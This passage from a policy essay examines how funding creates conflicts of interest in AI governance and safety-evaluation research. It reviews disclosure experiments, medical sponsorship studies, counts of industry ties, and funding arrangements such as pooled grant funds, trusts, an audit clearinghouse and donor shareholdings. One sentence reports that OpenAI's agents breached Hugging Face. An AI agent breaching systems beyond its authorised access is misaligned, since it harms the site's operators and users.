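Disclosure might also change what the conflicted person says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. Some of the 147 student participants were estimators, who saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed its value and earned more for accuracy. Others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and suggest a value to an estimator.

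In one group, advisers also earned more when estimators were accurate, and the estimators knew it. In two other groups, advisers earned more when estimators guessed too high, but the researchers told the estimators about this conflict in only one of them. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
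| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators trusted the advice less, and the average gap between advice and guess grew by about $2.50, but the advice rose by $4. Individual guesses were further off, and the average guess under disclosure came very close to the true average only because students tended to undervalue the jars, which partly cancelled the exaggeration.

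Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest may make advice more biased. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call *moral licensing*.

A second experiment in Cain's dissertation had 261 participants and used the sale prices of real houses. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds, so advisers could have benefited from a reputation for honesty. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested about $255,000.

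Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, covers a 2011 follow-up by the same three researchers. It lists one direct replication, by Sunita Sah in 2019, as successful. However, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made the recipients of advice less accurate. There is therefore better evidence that disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate than that it harms the people they advise.

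Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, did not find even the exaggeration. Deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing their interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, respond to other experiments, in which disclosure helped. They argue that disclosure works best when laboratory conditions make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in the original finding, but the objection is fair because bias in professional advice is often unintentional.

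Like the advisers, a developer's grantee knows more than the reader and has an interest in what the reader concludes. But the advisers were anonymous, gave a number without reasons, and earned more the higher the estimator guessed. A think tank signs its work, has to defend its argument, and can only guess how a conclusion will affect its next grant, so it seems less likely to exaggerate to overcome readers' distrust. Moral licensing is more plausible. An institute that has printed its funder's name on the cover might feel less need to pay for a hostile reviewer, though none of these experiments tested anything like that.

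### The limits of disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Disclosure protects readers only if they can estimate how far the conflict distorted the work and then correct for it, both of which are hard. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction. The students' answers moved towards the suggestion, and the warnings made no significant difference.

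The correction for a policy paper's funding may not be a number. A reader who learns that a developer funded a study of tax policy can't subtract 20% from its argument, and can't recover a section that the authors left out or a study that nobody funded.

Readers can also take a disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust the author more. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) found that people discounted conflicted advice more when the adviser added that the law required the disclosure. An evaluator following AEF-1's disclosure rules could similarly mention that the standard requires the disclosure. This would be easy to add, though it might also reduce trust in evaluators who had done nothing wrong.

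None of this is a good argument for secrecy. The groups that left the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition over its funding could not have made that choice without knowing who paid. But disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues for policies that resolve conflicts instead of only revealing them, and Graham et al. (2025) call for more evaluation of other remedies.

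An experiment on AI governance could vary the disclosure attached to a safety evaluation. Researchers could write a sound and a flawed version of the evaluation and show each reader one of them. Some readers would see only that a developer had paid for it. Others would also learn whether the developer could redact the text, what access it had refused, and whether the evaluators hoped to work for it again. A good disclosure would widen the gap in trust between the sound version and the flawed one. If it lowered trust in both equally, it would have the fault that Kesselheim found in medicine.

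## Statistical comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored research

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, medicine has hundreds of studies comparing company-funded research with other research because most clinical trials declare their funders and many are similar enough to combine. In technology, researchers have mostly counted ties to companies, which is a useful first step but doesn't measure bias.

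### Drugs and medical devices

The main medical review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that compiles health evidence. It combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies were favourable on each measure, those ratios would imply about 64% and 67% for company-sponsored ones. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The review covers papers up to early 2015 and is still the current version.

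Differences in study quality, as usually measured, did not explain the gap. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments and kept track of people who dropped out. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But these checks don't detect unpublished trials or weak comparison drugs.

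Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but this kind of comparison cannot establish that sponsorship is the cause, because companies may pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. For instance, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than a competitor, Prozac, in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

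Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective in trials involving its manufacturer than in trials that compared it with the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. Oostrom also found that companies tested better drugs and chose weaker competitors, so simple comparisons combine the effects of selection and bias. But a large gap remained after she controlled for selection.

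Most of that gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. Adding unpublished trials to the data shrank the gap. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other practices changed around the same time. Policy researchers rarely register their studies in advance, so if a developer or grantee drops a study with an awkward result, nobody can add it back into the data.

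### Recommendations

In medicine, the documents most like policy papers are those that make recommendations. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) compared authors and committee members who had financial conflicts of interest with those who had none. A ratio above 1 in the table means those with conflicts made favourable recommendations more often. The interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

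| Type of document | Number compared | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |

Each interval includes 1, so no single type of document provides firm evidence. Combining all the types gives a ratio of 1.26, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.44, but the reviewers had not planned this analysis. Fifteen of the 21 studies may also have compared unlike documents, such as guidelines on different drugs. The review is decent evidence that authors with conflicts of interest recommend products more often, but weaker evidence that the conflicts cause this.

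Company funding may affect conclusions more than measurements. In the 2017 Cochrane review, conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 company-sponsored sets of results, each combining many trials, with 25 without company sponsorship. All the company-sponsored sets had favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the others, but there was no important difference in the measured effects.

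*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal experiments on statins, a class of heart drugs, showed larger benefits when they had no company funding. Yet 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. Evidence usually constrains recommendations less in policy papers than in trials, so this pattern of more favourable conclusions without stronger results may be the one from medicine most likely to apply to AI governance.

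### Professors with company money

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), the best-known count in AI, used public records to check whether computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It classed faculty as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

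| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases | Possible range for all faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The last column shows what the share would be if none of the unknown cases had company funding, and if all of them did. Even the lower figure is substantial. But the rate is the same for AI ethics as for AI in general, so these figures give no sign that companies singled out ethics researchers.

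Abdalla and Abdalla also counted company-funded doctorates and past jobs, including internships. On that measure, 84% of all faculty with known histories had a tie, as did 32 of the 33 who worked on AI ethics. They also found that 10 of 17 position papers on AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present tie. This definition is very broad. It covers Mohamed Abdalla himself, who disclosed an internship at Google and still co-wrote a severe criticism of technology companies.

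The argument that these ties matter relies on an analogy with tobacco companies, which funded academics to improve their image, influence universities, steer research and find sympathetic experts. Internal documents uncovered in lawsuits revealed the tobacco companies' motives. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents for technology companies and did not claim to prove intent. They acknowledged choosing tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because early readers had been dismissive, but that reaction isn't evidence about technology companies. The study measured exposure to company money and did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

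### Ties in published papers

In research on language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, the measured extent of industry involvement can depend heavily on what is counted. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference. Forty-four had an author at a company, and 87 used a pre-trained model, nearly always one produced by a company. Industry's share of the recent models, datasets and earlier results that the papers relied on was more than three times its 13.3% share of the field's papers that year. Aitken and colleagues cautioned that this did not prove that industry had captured the field.

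Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, classified authors' affiliations in 58,687 papers from the same archive and found a company author on 28% of papers overall and on more than a third in 2024. Their figure for 2022 was 36%, nearly three times the 13.3% that Aitken and colleagues used. Three times 13.3% is about 40%, only slightly above 36%, so much of the apparent excess would disappear if Bosten and Kleinberg's figure is right. Both studies also relied on stated affiliations, so a university professor with a large company grant would count as purely academic.

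Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, past collaboration or employment. They counted ties recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure. About 49% of the papers had one, but readers could have identified a tie from only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

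Even the 49% is probably too low. For editors, the researchers could compare public funding records with CVs, and the public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Among papers with an academic editor, about a third had an editor with a recent tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that 80% of all the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers, but they assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named. A single past collaboration counted as a tie, so the estimate doesn't mean that companies influenced 80% of the papers.

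The study comes closest to measuring an effect in its analysis of topics, which found that company ties were unusually common in papers about people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in papers about platform dynamics. This fits the worry that company support shifts attention from products to users. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the support had changed anyone's research or had gone to people who already studied those subjects.

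### Influence on regulation

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can influence AI regulation, from lobbying to funding research, and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The researchers collected 25 of the articles themselves and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

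The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of their own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The total also depends on the coders' judgement. Two people coded each article separately and at first chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100, then settled their differences by discussion. One of the 27 labels, "playing victim", covers public complaints about unfair rules, so a company could receive it for objecting to a rule that really was unfair.

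Birhane and colleagues called the study descriptive and did not claim to measure how far companies had captured regulators, so it is most useful as a catalogue of tactics to investigate. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, 10 of whom named influence over academics as one of the industry's channels for shaping policy. Their answers are informed opinion about a risk and do not measure bias in research.

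### Obstacles to measuring bias

Selection is harder to rule out in policy research than in Oostrom's study, because think tanks don't write the same paper several times for different funders.

Undisclosed ties can also make real differences look smaller. Suppose that 60% of papers with company ties favour the industry, compared with 40% of independent papers. If ties are as common and as poorly disclosed as in the social media study, then out of every 100 papers, 20 have disclosed ties, 29 have undisclosed ties and 51 have none. A researcher who relies on disclosure will count the 29 papers with undisclosed ties as independent, raising that group's favourable rate to about 47%. The measured gap will then be about 13 percentage points instead of 20.

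There can also be too few unsponsored studies to compare against. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between company funding and effect size in heart trials, but companies had funded 88% of the trials. A similar shortage could arise in AI safety testing, where many of the people with enough expertise have worked for developers or received their support.

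Governance papers also lack a common outcome to compare, since one may recommend licensing developers while another proposes a tax on computing. Researchers could code whether each recommendation would increase or reduce developers' obligations. That would measure how favourable a paper is to developers, but it would not show whether the paper is right, because some proposed rules are bad and an unbiased author would oppose them.

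### A test with near-miss applicants

A better design would use a developer's list of applicants to compare those who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in ability and perhaps in outlook. The developer could make the comparison much stronger by choosing at random among applicants close to the cut-off. The researchers running the study would register their plan before the awards and later collect the work of both groups, including unpublished drafts.

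However, if the near-miss applicants never carry out their projects, comparing them with the winners would test the effect of having any funding at all. To test the effect of a developer's money, a foundation with no stake in AI companies could give the near-miss applicants grants of the same size on the same terms.

An assistant would then remove names, logos and acknowledgements from the papers so that the readers coding them don't know the funder. Two readers would separately judge whether each recommendation favours developers and whether the evidence supports it. The second judgement is needed because the medical studies suggest that conclusions can differ from results. The low initial agreement in Birhane and colleagues' study suggests that the readers would need to practise on other papers first. They would also guess who funded each paper, to check whether the text revealed the funder.

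Getting a large enough sample would be a serious difficulty. The study would need about 95 projects per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% of projects in one group and 40% in the other had favourable results. If the rates were 55% and 45%, it would need about 390 per group. OpenAI's policy programme made 14 awards, so the study would have to combine several developers' programmes or run for years.

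Bosten and Kleinberg suggest an easier option, comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. This would hold the person constant, but someone may take a job at a developer because their views have already changed. The applicant list could also be used to test for selection. Readers could code all the applicants' earlier papers, again without knowing who won a grant, and see whether the developer tended to choose people who already agreed with it.

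Even a large study comparing grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed out would probably underestimate a developer's influence. It would miss any effect of the developer's call for proposals on the questions that both groups chose. The unsuccessful applicants may also hope to win next time, which would give them much the same incentive to please the developer as winners who want their grants renewed.

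## Arrangements that separate the payer from the researcher

A developer that pays a researcher directly can choose the researcher, influence the question, stop paying and often see the draft early. Some institutions put an intermediary between the two to remove some of these powers. In other cases the developer commits its money years ahead, or the researcher refuses company money and looks for a different donor.

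### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the largest intermediary considered here. It funds technical research in fields such as cryptography and game theory rather than governance research, but it could be a model for governance grants.

The project began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, it also announced £12 million in new funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That brought the total to £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

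OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million grant that Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer. OpenAI wrote that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. This is believable for the first round, since experts had assessed a large pool of proposals before OpenAI joined. In later rounds, applicants will know from the start that OpenAI is a funder.

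Pooling the money also gives each grantee less reason to worry about losing a developer's support. Suppose a grantee publishes something that lowers the chance of OpenAI renewing its funding by 30 percentage points. If OpenAI funded the grantee directly, at the fund's average of £450,000 per project, the grantee's expected loss would be £135,000. With pooling, the fund's expected loss is £1.68 million, or £28,000 per project if spread evenly over 60 projects. This protection disappears if the fund's managers drop the grantee to keep OpenAI happy. They have some reason to do so, because the institute also needs developers' cooperation to test their models.

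Who directs the programme is harder to establish. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes it as "led by" an expert advisory board. The members include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. But Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, quotes an October 2026 answer in the House of Lords that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". If that is correct, "led by" was an overstatement, and Kolter had no vote on who received OpenAI's money.

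However, the advisers guide the programme's research focus, which could give them influence over the agenda. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, won a grant of up to £697,756. The government's answer did not address what interests the advisers had declared or whether any had stepped aside. Kahl also points out that the first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board, so it isn't known whether the advisers helped write it. None of this is evidence of favouritism, and the government could answer most of these questions by publishing the declarations.

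Once a project is under way, OpenAI has no obvious way to stop a single grant, although it could decline to support another round. Under its standard contract, DSIT can end the grants it pays for, but it has no say over what the researchers publish.

The fund does little to give researchers access to developers' models and internal information. Projects may receive computing and expert support, but OpenAI's announcement describes research that depends on access to frontier models as work that developers are uniquely placed to do. Much of the fund's portfolio avoids the problem because a theorist working on cryptography, unlike a researcher studying how developers handle accidents, doesn't need a company's internal information.

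### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. That October the Forum announced the AI Safety Fund to pay outside researchers for work such as developing better ways to test models. The fund had more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, initially ran the fund on the developers' behalf. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites the fund as a precedent for independent management. Such management can also ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. Even then, the separation was incomplete, since the fund's advisory committee was to include experts from AI companies alongside outsiders.

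The forum appears to have taken over the fund's management in 2025. If so, a body whose members are the developers now administers money for research on their products. The arrangement, which people still cite as independent, would then have lost its most useful feature, an outside administrator. It is unclear who now makes the final choice of grantees.

The fund still offers grantees some protection that a grant from one company would not. If a grantee embarrasses Google, Google could use its influence within the fund, but it could not withdraw the whole grant on its own. Like any group made up of developers, the fund offers little protection to a grantee that displeases all of them at once. The Alignment Project offers more protection in that case because it includes governments and charities.

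### Meta's Oversight Board trust

Meta's Oversight Board rules on disputed decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's platforms. It isn't a research organisation, but its funding is a useful precedent because Meta committed large sums in advance to a body that can overrule the company.

In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, pledged $130 million to a trust that pays the Oversight Board's members and staff, and it added $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case. The board publishes its own decisions. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

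Meta appointed the first trustees and chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, who then helped Meta choose the other members.

The larger weakness is that the money runs out. Facebook expected its first $130 million to last at least six years, which implies spending about $22 million a year. To sustain that from investment returns of 4% after inflation, the trust would need about $540 million, nearly twice what Meta had committed by 2022. The trust is therefore closer to a long prepayment than an endowment. The board has little financial reason to please Meta in the early years, but it has more as the balance falls and it needs Meta to renew the funding.

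In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, said that Meta had announced major changes to its content rules "hastily", outside its regular procedure. This criticism is some evidence that the trust protects the board's independence, although Meta had already made the changes without the board's agreement.

The trust, to which Facebook had committed $130 million by 2021, also gave the board no independent source of information. That year, after newspapers reported on a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review, the board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" with it.

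A developer could fund governance research in a similar way by putting five years of funding into a trust whose trustees it doesn't appoint. For an institute that spends $2 million a year, this would cost $10 million upfront, or a little less if the trust earned interest.

### A proposed clearinghouse

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a more thorough separation for AI audits in a Federation of American Scientists memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. They object that safety claims about AI rest on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies choose.

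Under one proposal, the US government would create a clearinghouse, and developers would opt in to a fee that finances audits. The clearinghouse would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign an auditor to each audit so that developers could not shop around for a lenient one. The proposal has much in common with the new system in the Gujarat experiment.

If the clearinghouse assigned audits at random among ten equally qualified firms, each would have a one in ten chance of getting the next one, so a firm would not lose future work by reporting an unwelcome finding. Firms would still have a reason to please the clearinghouse, because they would need to keep their accreditation, but this matters less if the clearinghouse wants accurate reports.

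The opt-in fee is the plan's weak point. Gujarat's factories had to submit audits by law, whereas a developer that disliked the clearinghouse's standards could stay out. If four developers each supplied a quarter of the budget, one of them could threaten to leave unless the standards were relaxed. One possible answer, which The Decoder attributes to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, is that corporate customers and insurers might insist on audits even if governments don't. A compulsory fee would be more reliable. American listed companies already pay one to support the board that oversees their auditors, although they still choose and pay the auditors themselves.

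A federal clearinghouse could also come under political control. The memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence. An Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said that officials at the US government's AI centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A clearinghouse under similar pressure might accredit auditors for their politics. Garcia and Siegel Singh would leave the audits to private firms, which would limit the damage but not prevent it.

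The clearinghouse plan would suit only research that a second team could check, such as whether a developer had kept its published safety commitments. A clearinghouse could not usefully assign a think tank to come up with original ideas about liability law. To ensure that auditors could see what they needed, the clearinghouse would also need either a legal power to demand access or a rule that developers grant it when they opt in.

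### When the donor owns the shares

Organisations that refuse company money, such as METR and IAPS, avoid these negotiations over payment and selection. They still need donors, and many donors interested in AI safety made their money in technology.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of several organisations discussed earlier, gets much of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares, according to Stan. Anthropic has since done so, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes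 nonprofits preparing to expand.

Such money can rise and fall with a developer's share price. In October 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the value of the 5% of Anthropic's shares pledged to its Public Benefit Fund at $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion. At the end of November the same number of shares was worth about $74 billion, because the share price was below the level assumed in that calculation.

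An individual evaluator does not necessarily have a strong reason to protect the developer's share price. Suppose an organisation with a $2 million budget gets 80% of it, or $1.6 million, from a foundation that holds a fifth of its assets in one developer's shares and cuts all its grants in proportion to its losses.

| Fall in the developer's shares | Fall in the foundation's assets | Organisation's loss |
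|---|---|---|
| 2%, after a damaging evaluation | 0.4% | $6,400 |
| 50%, in a general collapse of AI shares | 10% | $160,000 |

A single critical report would have to lower the share price a great deal before it noticeably reduced the organisation's budget. By comparison, the organisation's expected loss from displeasing a developer that gave it $400,000 directly was $120,000. The bigger danger is that a crash cuts many watchdogs' budgets at once, perhaps when developers under financial pressure are tempted to skimp on safety.

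Employees usually hold a larger part of their wealth in their employer's shares than a foundation does. Employees supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue. If their donations rose and fell in proportion to share prices, and OpenAI and Anthropic both lost half their value, Transluce would lose 19% of its revenue.

AI company employees may also be unusually keen on scrutiny. AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees who, according to its founder Miles Brundage, "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has an interest in saying this because he raises money for AVERI, but it is plausible that some engineers give because they have seen how their employers test models.

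### Bak-Coleman's map and the donors' reply

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the money and people connecting AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It finds a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

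Many of the charities are part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their ties to the movement. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an oil industry watchdog funded by oil investors through a charity. Bak-Coleman also applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict.

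Bak-Coleman built the map with extensive help from AI, describes it as far from exhaustive, and invites corrections, so its links need checking. Company and grant records confirm some of the most important ones. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. The other investors included Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Coefficient Giving recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. The grant gave Coefficient Giving a seat on OpenAI's board but no shares.

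These records show past investments and grants but not what the donors own now. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles (linking to a Forbes profile of Moskovitz and Tuna) and that former employees have sold their shares. Moving a stake into a charitable vehicle solves a different problem from selling it.

| What the donor does with the shares | Can the donor still profit? | Does the giving budget depend on the share price? | Does the donor still influence grants? |
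|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives them to a charity the donor controls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives them to a charity that others control | No | Yes | Little or none |
| Sells them and invests widely | Not from that developer | Much less | Yes |

A donor who gives shares in a developer to a charity makes a real sacrifice, so it would be unfair to accuse them of protecting a personal fortune. But until the charity sells the shares, its grantees' funding still depends on the developer's value. A donor who sells all their shares removes that dependence but can still decide which questions get studied.

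Outsiders can check only some donors' claims to have transferred their shares in an AI developer. American private foundations file public tax returns that list their investments, but the information is usually a year or more out of date. Many large donors use limited liability companies, which don't have to publish an equivalent return. Anthropic had to name holders of more than 5% of a class of its voting shares in its stock market filing, so a donor could own billions of dollars' worth without being listed. A donor who wants to be believed could publish the date and size of the transfer, and who now votes the shares.

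Selling shares doesn't fully address Bak-Coleman's wider point, which is about appearance. But the comparison with oil misses that investors who fund groups calling for strict AI rules are often paying for work that could lower the value of their own shares. Influence over the agenda seems a more realistic worry. If a few donors share a view of which AI risks matter most, the evaluators they fund will tend to test for those risks, whoever owns the shares.

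### The UN's scientific panel

The same dispute has arisen over the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members write a yearly assessment for governments. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported for Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. The acknowledgement in the title is a good reason to ask how the panel manages these conflicts, but it isn't evidence that they changed its findings.

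At least one tie of this kind is easy to trace. Bengio co-chairs the panel and is co-president of LawZero, whose backers at its launch in 2025 included Tallinn, the lead investor in Anthropic's 2021 round. The panel's own funders are more distant from the developers. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, list them as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. (Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it has received Omidyar money too.)

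The United Nations' *FAQ*, which predates the Byline Times story, states that panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, and that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on recusal where necessary.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's first report gave no amounts or conditions for its funding and no declarations by individual members. They don't doubt the members' integrity, and the UN may have handled every conflict properly, but readers can't check. They propose published declarations, a standing committee with rules on recusal, and pooled contributions that no donor can tie to a particular output. Publishing declarations should not be hard, since the European Medicines Agency already publishes those of its experts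 in a searchable database.

### Which channels each arrangement closes

In the table, "closed" means that a developer can't use the channel to influence the work. The clearinghouse column describes the case where Congress adopts the proposal and the clearinghouse assigns auditors neutrally.

| Channel | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Proposed clearinghouse | Oversight Board trust | Refusing company money |
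|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the recipient | Mostly closed | Not clear under current management | Closed | Partly open, since Meta chose the first trustees and co-chairs | Closed |
| Steering the question | Partly open, through an adviser on OpenAI's board | Open, since developers set the fund's purpose | Depends on who writes the standards | Partly open, since Meta helped set the board's remit | Mostly closed |
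| Stopping the money | Weakened by pooling | Weakened, unless developers act together | Closed for one auditor, open for the clearinghouse | Closed until the money runs low | Closed, though donors may hold developers' shares |
| Changing the text | Closed under DSIT's terms | Not clear | Not settled | Closed | Open if an access agreement allows it |
| Controlling access | Open | Open | Open without a legal duty | Open | Open |

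The last row is the same for every arrangement because none of them, by itself, requires a developer to disclose anything. The UN panel has this problem even though no developer funds it. According to Tucker and colleagues, the panel's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, although the panel warns in its own report about developers assessing themselves.

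Recent agreements give evaluators more access, but developers still decide who gets it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Since METR takes no company money either, Anthropic's main remaining means of influence is its power to choose evaluators. It chose METR, along with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others about joining them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back, or one hoping for a first invitation, has a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic however it is funded.
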